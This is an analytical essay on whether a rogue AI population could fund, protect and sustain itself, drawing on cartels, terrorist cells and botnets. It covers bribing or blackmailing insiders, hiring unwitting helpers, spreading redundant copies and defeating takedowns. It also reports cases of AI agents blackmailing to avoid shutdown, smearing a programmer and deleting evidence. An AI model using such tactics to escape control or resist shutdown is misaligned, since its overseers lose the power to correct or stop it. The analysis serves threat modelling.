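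Outlawed groups can steal enough to rent a large amount of computing power. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Chainalysis estimates that they stole $2.02 billion that year and at least $6.75 billion in all. The 2025 total would rent more than 9,600 K3 machines for a year, nearly two and a half times as many as the entire income of the ransomware business would.

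The Bybit theft also shows how hard it is to recover stolen cryptocurrency, even when many people are looking for it. Within a week, the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft and published the thieves' wallet addresses, and Bybit offered a reward to anyone who helped freeze the money. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of 28%. Exchanges and others had frozen less than 4%.

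A rogue AI might match North Korea's hacking, the part of the operation that depends most on technical skill, but the state contributes much of the rest. North Korea picks out talented children and trains them for years, and its hackers face no danger of arrest at home. It can hold stolen coins for as long as it likes, whereas an AI renting servers could be shut down if it missed a payment. It also has bankers posted abroad and long-standing contacts with Chinese brokers who convert the money. In 2020 the United States charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million for it. North Korea also used the Cambodian company Huione, which according to the US Treasury laundered at least $4 billion for criminals, including $37 million from North Korean thefts.

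North Korea also sends thousands of computer specialists to work remotely for foreign companies under false names. An AI looking for honest work would be in a similar position, with marketable skills but no identity it could safely use. At her house in Arizona, Christina Chapman kept laptops that American employers had sent to these workers, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million, about enough to rent 80 K3 machines for a year. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, but the workers were out of its reach, and North Korea could look for someone else to host the laptops.

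## What does corruption buy, and could an AI buy it?

Christina Chapman gave North Korea's remote workers an American address with a real person living at it, which they couldn't get remotely. Outlawed organisations buy help from all sorts of people, including those whose job is to stop them. They mostly want four things from officials and from insiders at banks, ports and companies: warnings of raids and investigations, inaction from people who ought to pursue them, access to guarded places and systems, and action against their rivals.

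### What the Sinaloa cartel bought

The Sinaloa cartel got all four from Genaro García Luna, according to the American prosecutors who won his conviction. He ran Mexico's Federal Investigative Agency from 2001 to 2005, and as secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012 he controlled the Federal Police. DEA's *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Convicted* (2023) lists what the cartel received for millions of dollars in bribes. His police leaked information about investigations, let shipments through, guarded cartel members and let them wear police uniforms and badges. At Mexico City's airport, they helped unload cocaine from planes and delivered it to the cartel. He also helped the cartel attack competing traffickers.

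The bribes were a small expense for the cartel. *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reports that Garcia Luna helped bring more than a million kilograms of cocaine into the United States. At a rough wholesale price of $20,000 a kilogram, that would be worth $20 billion. The bribes rose as the cartel grew, and his help had made that growth easier.

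In October 2024 a judge sentenced García Luna to 460 months in prison. He denies everything, and his lawyers have appealed. Jersey Evening Post's *Mexico's ex-security chief jailed for 38 years in US* reports his claim that the case rested on false information from criminals and the Mexican government. Former senior cartel members did give much of the evidence, and such witnesses often hope for shorter sentences. But the jury believed them, and the judge later found that García Luna had tried to bribe fellow prisoners to give false testimony in his favour.

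### A bribe with a threat behind it

New judges in Colombia often used to receive a short message from the drug cartels in their first week: "Plata o plomo?", meaning silver or lead. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, built a model of this offer. An official earns a wage *w*. A group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* if the official refuses. Taking part in a corrupt deal costs the official *c*, which covers a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the secret and the risk of prison. The official accepts if

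*w + b − c ≥ w − p*, which simplifies to *b ≥ c − p*

Suppose *c* is worth $100,000 to an official. A group that can only pay has to offer $100,000. If it can also threaten harm that the official would pay $60,000 to avoid, it only has to offer $40,000. The official then ends up $60,000 worse off than if the group had never approached them, whether they accept or refuse.

Threats cost the group little because it carries them out only against people who refuse. Suppose one official in five refuses any offer, and punishing that official costs the group $50,000. Without threats, the group would pay the other four $100,000 each. With threats, it pays them $40,000 each, and spreading the cost of the punishment over their four favours brings the cost of each favour to $52,500. The group would therefore buy a favour worth $60,000 to it only if it could use threats. The model therefore predicts more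 corruption where violence is cheap. It also predicts worse officials, because able people will avoid a job that brings such offers.

Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits as threats alongside violence, and an official may fear them almost as much as a beating. But the official has to believe the threat, and Dal Bó and colleagues assume in their model that he does. Colombian mayors readily believed the FARC in June 2002, when it told 463 of them to resign or face kidnapping or death. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

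Governments often try to prevent corruption by paying officials more. In *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian local politicians, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminals also attacked them more. This fits the model fairly well, since a group that can hurt officials has more reason to do so when they become more expensive to bribe.

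### Protection rackets and why they collapse

A single bribe buys one favour, but traffickers who move drugs every week want a standing arrangement with officials. Snyder and Duran-Martinez (2009), in *Does illegality breed violence?*, call this a state-sponsored protection racket. Officials leave a criminal organisation alone, or enforce the law only against its rivals, in exchange for a share of its profits. In Mexico, traffickers also had to inform on competitors and supply the police with enough arrests to satisfy the United States.

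Officials and criminals both have to be able to keep their promises. Officials must be strong enough to enforce the law, since criminals won't pay for protection from police who can't hurt them. The criminals must control their members well enough to pay on time and avoid murders that embarrass the officials. Officials also need to expect to stay in their posts, because someone who may be gone in six months will take what he can now. The area an official controls should roughly match the area where the group operates, or the group will have to pay again at every boundary.

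Competition between criminal groups raises the price of an official's protection. Snyder and Duran-Martinez reason that if only one group wanted protection, it would have to pay just more than the official could gain by arresting its members, perhaps a promotion and praise. With two groups bidding, each will pay up to what it would lose by going out of business, which is usually far more. Officials therefore prefer to keep several groups in business.

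Mexico had an arrangement like this from the 1940s until the late 1980s. One party, the PRI, held almost every important office, so a deal made in the capital held across the country. Then the PRI began to lose state elections, starting with Baja California in 1989. Reformers in the attorney general's office fired many corrupt officials and moved the others around. In 1996 they divided the country among three deputies, each covering a scattered set of states, and traffickers could no longer tell whom to pay. Colombian cocaine brought in new groups and much more money to fight over. The Gulf cartel formed its first paramilitary unit in 1997.

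Snyder and Duran-Martinez admit that they have little evidence that violence rose as a result. Nobody kept separate figures for drug killings in the 1990s, and Mexico's overall murder rate fell during the decade. They do find that neighbouring states had similar murder rates until 1996 and that this pattern disappeared in 1997, but they call the result tentative. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, cites a similar argument by the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter that dismissing many corrupt officials at once causes violence because traffickers have to look for new protectors.

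García Luna held office after this collapse. Protection had become less reliable when the old racket ended, but a rich cartel could still buy a great deal of it from one well-placed official. Honest reform may therefore make an outlawed organisation's operations more dangerous without threatening its survival, at least while its income lasts.

### Silence from ordinary people

Officials are few, but a guerrilla band or a cocaine laboratory usually has hundreds of neighbours who could report it. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that most civilians cooperate with whichever side controls their area, whatever they think of its cause, because the other side can't protect them. Control also brings information, because people dare to denounce their neighbours only to a side they expect to stay. An armed group needs that information to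 punish the actual informers. Otherwise it kills more or less at random, which backfires because people gain nothing by staying out of trouble.

Fear is only part of why people cooperate with armed groups. Ana Arjona's *Rebelocracy* (2016) examines how these groups treated communities during Colombia's civil war. Groups that expected to stay usually set rules and kept to them, and many settled debts, land disputes and family quarrels. In return they got obedience, information and recruits. Groups that were poorly disciplined or fighting a rival for the same place took what they could. Communities that already had courts and leaders they respected were better able to limit the rebels to collecting taxes and keeping order.

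Cartels do some of this too. Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, built hundreds of houses for poor families in the city, and Mexican cartels handed out boxes of food during the pandemic. Cartels are also large employers in places with few other jobs. A lookout who earns a wage from a cartel has a reason to keep quiet even if he isn't afraid of the cartel.

A rogue AI would control no territory in Kalyvas's sense. The people most likely to notice it would be data-centre technicians, fraud investigators and the owners of hacked computers, and they could report it from a safe distance. It also couldn't protect a village from bandits. It might offer money, advice or company, and some people do become attached to AI models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users' protests led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. But OpenAI withdrew it again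 in February 2026, despite more protests. This suggests that a popular rogue AI would have some defenders, but it is weak evidence that people would shelter one, because the users were complaining about a product and took no risks to hide the model.

### What an AI would want to buy

Much of what García Luna sold has an equivalent that would help a rogue AI, though the sellers would more often be company employees than ministers.

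| Favour | What the Sinaloa cartel got | What a rogue AI might want | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Leaks about investigations | News that someone is looking for it | Police officers, or security staff at an AI or cloud company |
| Inaction | Safe passage for drugs | A suspicious account that stays open | Staff who check customers |
| Access | Uniforms, badges and help at the airport | A place for machines and a name on the contract | Data-centre staff or a company owner |
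| Action against rivals | Police help in attacking other cartels | Probably little, unless other rogue agents compete with it | Police officers or security staff |

Criminals already buy such favours remotely. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its support workers abroad to copy customers' records, then demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. An AI with money and a messaging account could make a similar offer, but the recipient might report it. Also in 2025, a ransomware group offered a BBC reporter a share of the ransom for access to the BBC's network. He told his employer and wrote an article about the offer.

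Lasting protection would be harder to arrange. The bribe has to exceed what the official would gain by enforcing the law, and catching a notorious rogue AI might make the official famous. An obscure agent that paid its bills would be cheaper to protect. The official would also want to know that the agents could keep to the deal. If the population were split into separate cells, as Wijk imagined, no cell could promise that the others would do so. Each cell would need its own protector in every country where it had machines.

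### Helpers who don't know whom they serve

An AI could avoid bribery by hiring people who think the job is honest. In the model's terms, deception reduces *c*, the cost of taking part, almost to zero, so an ordinary wage is enough. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes this way, by dividing a plan into errands that each look harmless. English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but not her. If an AI did the planning, there might be nobody for a court to convict. Krook proposes holding hired workers responsible for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm. That would raise *c* again, and people would ask more questions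 before taking a job.

RentAHuman, a marketplace for such errands, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible there two weeks later. Of these, 99 were posted through software channels, and the median pay across the site was $25. Different accounts offered to pay people to photograph a glacier, to phone a public library and report what they learned, and to meet a man in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The site described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, so workers couldn't tell whether a person or a program was hiring them.

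It is unclear how much work anyone did. The site listed only 37 tasks as completed and recorded no hired worker for 35 of them. People may also have been running the software accounts. One of the researchers took a small task, following an Instagram page, and sent proof, but received no acceptance or payment. Some tasks were plainly improper, such as opening email accounts in bulk or posing as someone else in job interviews. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 tasks with one false alarm, though a careful employer could get past them by rewording its advertisement. The study is decent evidence that an AI can advertise for helpers cheaply, but weak evidence that it can rely on them.

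The best-documented case of an AI employer is lawful. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). SFist (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell the workers up front in their interviews that their boss would be an AI. Luna also forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to persuade a worker at the last minute to come in. Later it spent months giving an employee warnings and extra training, and people had to remind it of its own rules before it recommended firing the employee (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*).

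Luna shows that an agent can find, interview and manage staff, if not very well. But people signed the lease, helped with the permits and served as the legal employer, and a rogue AI would have the most trouble with these jobs. One accomplice with a real company could do all three, and could also visit a bank or meet a suspicious supplier in person. He would be far more useful to an AI than a hundred people running errands, but he would probably have to know, or at least suspect, what he was doing.

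### Threats without a body

Cartels can pay smaller bribes because they can kill people. A rogue AI would have to start with the other punishments in the model, smears and legal trouble, and AI agents have already tried something similar. In February 2026, after a volunteer programmer rejected its code, an agent wrote and published what the programmer called a "hit piece" about them. Krook treats this as a case of an agent acting without instructions. The programmer publicised the attack and didn't give in. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down.

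Blackmail suits an AI rather well, because it can search a huge number of stolen messages for secrets, and its threat to publish them is easy to believe when publishing takes almost no effort. Taking a bribe also gives an insider something to hide, so one who has helped once may find it hard to stop. But blackmail works only on people with secrets, and a target who goes to the police gives them a new lead.

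An AI could also try to hire people to commit violence. In April 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force against gangs that recruit strangers online, many of them teenagers, for shootings and bombings. The gangs' success means that lacking a body wouldn't entirely stop an AI from threatening violence. Still, inexperienced recruits are easy to catch, and police across Europe made nearly 200 arrests in the task force's first six months. If an AI ordered a killing, police would also be investigating a murder, not just a computer crime.

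### Trust and informers

Criminals have trouble trusting each other because a partner may secretly be a police officer or plan to steal from them. Diego Gambetta, a sociologist who studied the Sicilian mafia, argued in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) that they look for signs an impostor couldn't easily fake, such as years in prison. They also hold compromising information about each other, so that each has something to lose by talking. Lusthaus found that criminals online make do with ratings and escrow, and that many still prefer to work with people they have met.

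An AI could build a good reputation on a criminal forum by paying promptly for a year, but it couldn't gain the trust that comes from having been to prison or grown up on the same street. It could keep evidence of a helper's crimes, but the helper might know where its machines were, which would give him a similar hold over it. Outright deception worked poorly in the most serious case known so far. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times in 2026 and found that in ten runs agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reports that the agent created a second account, which posed as an impartial developer and praised the code. A reviewer flagged the code as likely malware anyway, and the agent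 deleted the evidence. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and relaxed some safeguards, so the case is better evidence of what agents will try than of how often they would get the chance.

Informers may be the bigger problem. García Luna was convicted partly because former cartel leaders testified against him, even though their organisation kills informers. Someone who works for an AI has less to fear and could offer the police valuable information. An innocent helper has even less reason to keep quiet, though he may know only an account name and an address. If each helper had a 2% chance of talking in any month (an invented figure), one helper would have about a 22% chance of talking within a year, and the chance that at least one of ten talked would be about 91%. An AI could limit what each helper knew, but those who looked after its machines would have to know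 where the machines were.

Copies of the AI might trust one another more than criminals do, since they have no separate families to protect or prison sentences to reduce. But police who seized a self-hosted agent's machine might obtain its weights, notes and passwords. They could then run the agent themselves, try thousands of questions on it, and send messages to the other copies in its name. Trust is a good example of the question Campedelli (2025) raises in *A Criminology of Machines*, which is whether theories of crime developed for humans will explain the behaviour of AI agents.

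## How does redundancy keep a network alive, and what would copying change?

If police capture one copy of a rogue AI and impersonate it, the damage depends on how many other copies it was in touch with. Outlawed organisations have the same problem with arrested members. In a group of 100 where everyone knows everyone, one informer can give away the other 99. If the group splits into twenty cells of five that know nothing about each other, the informer can give away only the other four in their cell. But the cells can't share money, warn each other or plan anything together. Spare members help an organisation survive only if enough of them escape each loss and can still work together.

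### What secrecy costs

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) treats this as an economic problem. Members who know more about each other cooperate better, but each of them can also tell the police more. This trade-off can lead one group to form a hierarchy and another to split into cells, and which is better depends partly on how the police pursue them.

How secretive a group can be also depends on how soon it needs results. Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit compared a drug-importing network in Montreal with the September 11 hijackers in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks* (2007). The importers had to keep deliveries moving and people paid, so they stayed in close contact with a core of organisers, which exposed those organisers. The hijackers had one job and a long time to prepare, so they could limit their contacts. An AI could wait that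 long only as stored weights. While running, it is more like the importers, because it has to pay for its computers every month.

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Shapiro explains that secrecy also makes an organisation harder to control. Leaders have to delegate, and the people who carry out attacks often have different aims from their leaders. Leaders can supervise and punish them, but every report, meeting and expense claim is something the police might find. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) lists four conditions that determine how hard it is to choose between control and secrecy: how far members disagree with their leaders, how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks will help the cause, and how much pressure the government is applying.

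*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) reviews 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. Fifty-seven described serious problems between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned records or checks that could have helped the authorities. Al-Qaeda's military commander once scolded an explosives expert for keeping 35,000 rupees left over from an air fare. In 1986 French police found documents belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan damaging raids. A year later the French caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure. Memoirs are a biased source, but they probably understate the paperwork, since few readers want to hear about it.

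The Provisional IRA fits Shapiro's argument poorly. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations into cells, and it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that it had adopted new methods of organisation, which terrorists rarely do. Marone asks what these methods were and whether they are really rare. If better methods can soften the trade-off between security, efficiency and control, an AI population might find some too.

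Copies of one model may still face the control problem, even though they start with the same goals. Shapiro (2008) explains in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* that people who want exactly the same thing can still disagree about what to do if they have different information or interpret the same information differently. In 1999 the leader of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon, but the command's members held back for months because they thought the conflict there was political, not religious.

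Separate AI cells would constantly act without knowing what the others had done. One cell might see an easy theft at a company, unaware that another had robbed it a week earlier and that the police were now watching it. The cells could avoid such mistakes by exchanging messages, but then anyone who captured one cell could follow the messages to the others.

### How damaged networks recover

*A preliminary theory of dark network resilience* (Bakker, Raab and Milward, 2012) offers an account of how "dark networks", which operate secretly and illegally, survive attacks. It examines three: the FARC, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and MK, the armed wing of the African National Congress under apartheid. An attack can deprive such a network of resources, such as money and weapons, and of legitimacy, which is people's belief that it deserves support. Those losses affect whether the network can replace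 lost members, rebuild connections between those who remain, and balance dividing into separate units with keeping the units coordinated.

MK recovered its numbers mainly because people wanted to join. The South African police broke it up inside the country in the early 1960s, but it survived in exile, and thousands of young people left the country to join it after the Soweto uprising of 1976. The ANC also won support abroad by promising to follow the Geneva Conventions. The Tamil Tigers, by contrast, lost credibility among Tamils by negotiating in bad faith. They also lost many of their best fighters and replaced them by conscription, which reduced their support further. The Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009.

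The theory fits these cases well, but Bakker and colleagues derived it from them. All three groups lasted for decades, so the theory also has the usual bias towards long survivors.

For two years in the mid-1990s, police in Montreal repeatedly seized a drug importation network's shipments but put off arrests until the end so they could listen to how its members reacted. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, found that the network became less centralised and that its most important members changed. They suggest that this flexibility, usually considered a strength, may have made the network's eventual collapse worse under such close surveillance.

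Simulations can test many attacks on the same network, which police can't do. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot built one in 2014 from Dutch police intelligence and arrest records covering January 2008 to January 2012. According to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they reconstructed a regional criminal network, kept only the people involved in growing cannabis, and mapped the roles the business needs. Many roles were common and easy to refill, but others were harder to replace, including coordinators, the owners of shops that sell growing equipment, and specialists such as those who tamper with the electricity supply.

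Duijn and colleagues then removed people from the simulated network in five ways. Two targeted well-connected people, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one picked people at random. After each removal, the survivors formed new links under one of three recovery rules. None of the five strategies worked well, and in some cases the network became more efficient. They think the original network was wasteful and its members had no reason to improve it until the removals forced them to reorganise.

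The researchers still saw reasons for police to keep attacking these networks. A more efficient network is also more visible, so its new central figures become easier to find, and repeated attacks should eventually weaken it. Attacks were also more effective against recently formed networks than against old ones. However, *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) points out that the simulation let surviving members rearrange their links but never added new people. Real traffickers can recruit, so in this respect the simulation probably understates how well they recover.

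A later Dutch study, *The Paradox of Intervention* (Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), modelled criminal networks using police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. People in the data had between one and nine roles each and tended to work with others whose roles differed from their own. In the model, each person decides whether crime is still worthwhile by weighing the gains from working with others against the risk of getting caught. Arresting people who linked separate parts of the network reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. Some attacks left a network with more crime but fewer connections, which made it harder for the police to see. Adding connections could make a criminal network collapse, because each extra contact increased the risk of getting caught.

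The results varied widely between runs, with crime moving up to 50% above or below its starting level. The researchers fitted the model to the shape of the real network but didn't check its predictions against real arrests. The finding that networks often recover is therefore more convincing than any ranking of police tactics. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), the researchers recommend continuous pressure that adapts as a network changes, instead of single large operations.

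Online markets allow other kinds of attack. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 deals among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked if the attack was large. When the attackers could reach only a small part of the market, they prevented more deals by removing many marginal users or by flooding the market with misleading signals.

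Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, found that drug networks that put efficiency first recovered from arrests in different ways from those that put security first. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008) that researchers have exaggerated the advantages of loose networks, which often share information badly and struggle to act together.

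### Many cells and one shared weakness

A simple probability model shows how much redundancy helps. Let *b* again be the rate at which an average cell founds new cells, and *d* the rate at which it is lost, both now per month. If *d* is at least as large as *b*, the population of cells is certain to die out eventually. If *b* is larger, the population will probably grow, but a run of early losses can still wipe it out.

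Let *q* be the probability that one cell and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to the cell is either its own destruction, with probability *d / (b + d)*, or the founding of a second cell, with probability *b / (b + d)*. In the second case there are two cells, and both lines have to die out, which has probability *q²*. So

*q = d / (b + d) + q² × b / (b + d)*

The equation has two solutions, *q = 1* and *q = d / b*, and the smaller one is correct when *b* exceeds *d*. A population of *n* cells disappears only if every one of the *n* lines does, so its chance of dying out is

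*(d / b)ⁿ*

With the invented values *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.08, a single cell has an 80% chance of leaving no surviving line. For ten cells, the chance is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Each extra cell cuts the risk by a fifth, which is why spreading out looks attractive.

The calculation assumes that the cells fail independently. A common-cause failure would destroy every cell. If it has a 2% chance of happening each month, the chance of avoiding it for three years is 0.98 to the 36th power, or about 48%. The table combines the two risks.

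| Cells at the start | Dies out eventually, separate losses only | Lasts three years, separate losses only | Lasts three years, shared failure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 47% |
| 20 | 1% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | almost 100% | 48% |

Adding cells beyond about ten barely improves the network's chance of survival. Halving the monthly risk of the shared failure from 2% to 1% would help far more, raising the chance of lasting three years to about 70%. If the risk stays at 2%, the chance of lasting ten years is only about 9%, however many cells there are. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real rates.

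The formula also assumes that *b* and *d* stay the same as the population grows. If *d* rises with size, as in the first section's example, the population levels off. A population that levels off at 200 copies is very unlikely to lose them all through separate accidents. If pursuers can hold it to two or three copies, though, each month it risks losing them all. Pursuers who keep it that low will eventually eliminate it, provided nobody restarts the stored weights.

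In 2020, many criminal gangs had a shared weakness of this kind because they used encrypted phones from the same company, EncroChat. The phones had about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. French and Dutch police broke into the system and read the messages for months. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide by 2023, including members of gangs that had never heard of each other. But the drug trade also had buyers, suppliers and other people who had never owned one of the phones. Van Elteren and colleagues note that Dutch authorities were reporting huge drug seizures in Rotterdam within months and that British drug markets quickly recovered. A rogue AI population would have fewer outsiders like these to help it recover.

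### What copying changes

Copying solves the problem that ruined the Tamil Tigers, who couldn't replace good fighters with willing recruits. The weights of Kimi K3 would take 26 minutes to transfer at a gigabyte a second, the speed Wijk assumed for links between machines. The new copy would have every skill the old one had.

Copying also removes one of the strategies that Duijn and colleagues tested. Police can target the electrician in a cannabis network because few other members can do the job. Identical copies all have the same skills, so none is hard to replace. The scarce resources are outside the model: the machine, the account that pays for it and perhaps the person who signed the contract. These limit how fast the population can grow, however quickly the model can be copied. Investigators who applied the same analysis of roles would focus on those suppliers and helpers.

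A spare copy is also easier to maintain than a guerrilla held in reserve, who needs food, may complain and can be arrested while visiting family. The copy is just a file on a disk, but whatever is meant to start it after the other copies are gone has to survive too.

Identical copies also share their weaknesses. If investigators find a message that gets one copy to reveal where it is running, they can send it to every suspicious agent they meet. If the copies all use the same program to control their browsers and files, one flaw in that program may expose them all. Security companies already exploit this sameness in ordinary malware by writing a detection rule from one sample and sending it to millions of computers. A cloud company that had studied one rogue customer could search other customers' accounts for similar patterns of use.

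Some of the sameness could be deliberate. In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf suggested building features into models that would let other computers identify them or limit what they could do. He admitted that bad actors could remove or omit these features, but thought they might still be of some use. They would help most against an escaped model that couldn't, or didn't, alter itself.

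If the cells were identical copies, the first to discover a weakness could also send a fix to the others, and it would probably work for all of them. The cells would need a way to reach each other and a reason to trust the fixes they receive. Anyone who took over that channel could send every cell a false fix.

### Conficker and GameOver Zeus

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are the existing software most like this kind of population. Two of the best known, Conficker and GameOver Zeus, ended very differently.

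The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Each infected machine looked for instructions at a list of internet addresses that changed daily. Technology companies and researchers formed a working group that registered or blocked the addresses before Conficker's makers could use them, so the machines contacted the defenders instead. Security people call this sinkholing. The makers released new versions to get round this defense, but seem to have given up during 2009.

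The infection lasted long after they lost interest in it. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten studied the records of these contacts in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. Owners removed Conficker even more slowly than they replaced Windows XP, the old operating system on which much of it ran. National cleanup campaigns made no visible difference.

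This is strong evidence that software can remain on neglected machines for years after a well-organised campaign against it. But those machines had stopped doing anything for Conficker's makers, because they couldn't get instructions and couldn't choose new actions without them. A self-hosted AI agent makes its own decisions, so blocking its contact with everyone else wouldn't make it harmless in the same way. A service-dependent agent cut off by its supplier would be closer to Conficker.

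The GameOver Zeus botnet had no central server for the police to seize. From 2011, its infected computers kept lists of one another and passed instructions along. At its height it had between half a million and a million machines. Criminals used it to steal from bank accounts and to spread the CryptoLocker ransomware, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Security researchers had tried to break it up before, but its operators had regained control.

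The successful attempt began at the end of May 2014, when the FBI, police forces from several other countries and a group of security companies fed false entries into the machines' lists. The machines lost touch with each other and contacted a server the investigators controlled. At the same time, the investigators blocked the backup addresses and seized servers the operators used. The operators lost the whole network within days. Having hundreds of thousands of machines did not protect it, because they all accepted new entries in the same way.

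Many of the computers stayed infected for a while, as with Conficker, and their owners had to clean them one at a time. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the network but could not arrest him. A new version of the malware appeared that July without the system of shared lists, and it never became as important as the original. One coordinated operation had made a decentralised network nearly useless, but the operation took years of study to prepare, and the people who ran the network were free to start again.

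An AI population would be harder to disrupt if its copies could notice that their messages had become strange and stop trusting them. The GameOver Zeus botnet had rules for checking its peer lists but could not make that kind of judgement. This ability would help only if the copies used it before the false messages took effect, and investigators who had captured a copy could test their messages on it first.

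### Would variation help?

A population could protect itself by using several different models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has two kinds of cell, and that each kind faces a separate 2% chance a month of a common-cause failure. Within three years, each kind has about a 52% chance of failing this way, and the chance that both do is about 27%. At least one kind therefore escapes in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a population with only one kind. A third kind would raise the 73% to 86%.

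These figures hold only if the kinds share nothing important, which would be difficult to achieve. If both kinds use the same payment service, and it has a 0.5% chance a month of failing in a way that kills them all, the chance of survival with two kinds falls from 73% to about 61%. They might also depend on the same cloud company, open-source program or human accomplice. Varying the weights wouldn't remove any of these shared dependencies.

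If Wijk's separate cells all ran the same model, they would often answer the same question the same way. A hundred copies that each look for the safest hosting company may all choose the same one, and a shutdown there would stop them all. They could choose at random from a longer list, but most would then use a company they thought was less safe.

If the models themselves varied, some of the problems of human organisations would return. Some cells would be less capable than others. A repair that worked for one model might not work for another, so each kind would have to find and fix its own faults. Different models may also have different goals, which is the first of Shapiro's conditions for losing control. One kind of cell might prefer to earn money without attracting attention, while another commits thefts that bring the police after both. The population could write common rules and check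 that its members kept them, but this would create the sort of records that the French found in the chair factory.

Having different kinds of cells causes the least difficulty if the cells have nothing to do with each other. They would then be separate small populations, and enemies would find it hard to eliminate them all, but they couldn't pool money for a large project or warn each other of danger. These limits would be less of a problem for a population trying only to survive than for one seeking power.

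### The lesson of computer worms

Rohlf's main objection to the idea of a self-replicating AI is based on the history of computer worms, programs that break into a machine, copy themselves onto it and use it to attack others. Early worms could reach more than a tenth of the computers on the internet within hours. These outbreaks were common until the 2010s and then became rare, although worms remained technically possible.

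Rohlf gives several reasons. Companies repaired flaws faster, and new protections made the remaining ones harder to exploit. Defenders got better at spotting outbreaks and organised themselves to neutralise them, as they had with Conficker. The internet became less uniform, so a single method of attack worked on fewer machines. Flaws also became more valuable to spies and criminals, who preferred to use them quietly because a worm attracts so much attention that it soon reveals the flaw it depends on.

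Rohlf also saw cost as a limit, because an agent, unlike a worm, has to pay for particular chips or steal them. Rohlf thought lawful online work could plausibly cover the running costs, but not the much higher cost of training new models. Ransomware might bring in enough for training but would attract investigators. The agent could also cut costs by running at lower precision on cheaper hardware. Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

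That forecast rested partly on the models of 2024, which couldn't find and exploit unfamiliar flaws well enough. This part of the argument is now out of date, because AI agents have since broken into real companies. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) answer the historical part in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so repairing a few flaws could stop them, but an AI can work out a new attack for each machine. Their worm did this in an isolated test network full of common flaws and spread to most of the machines.

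The reply answers two of Rohlf's reasons well, faster repairs and a less uniform internet, but it is weaker on detection. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so the test can't show how long its copies would last if defenders were looking for them. However varied the worm's attacks are, each copy still has to run a model somewhere. Defenders who learned to recognise that model where it shouldn't be running would catch copies however they had arrived.

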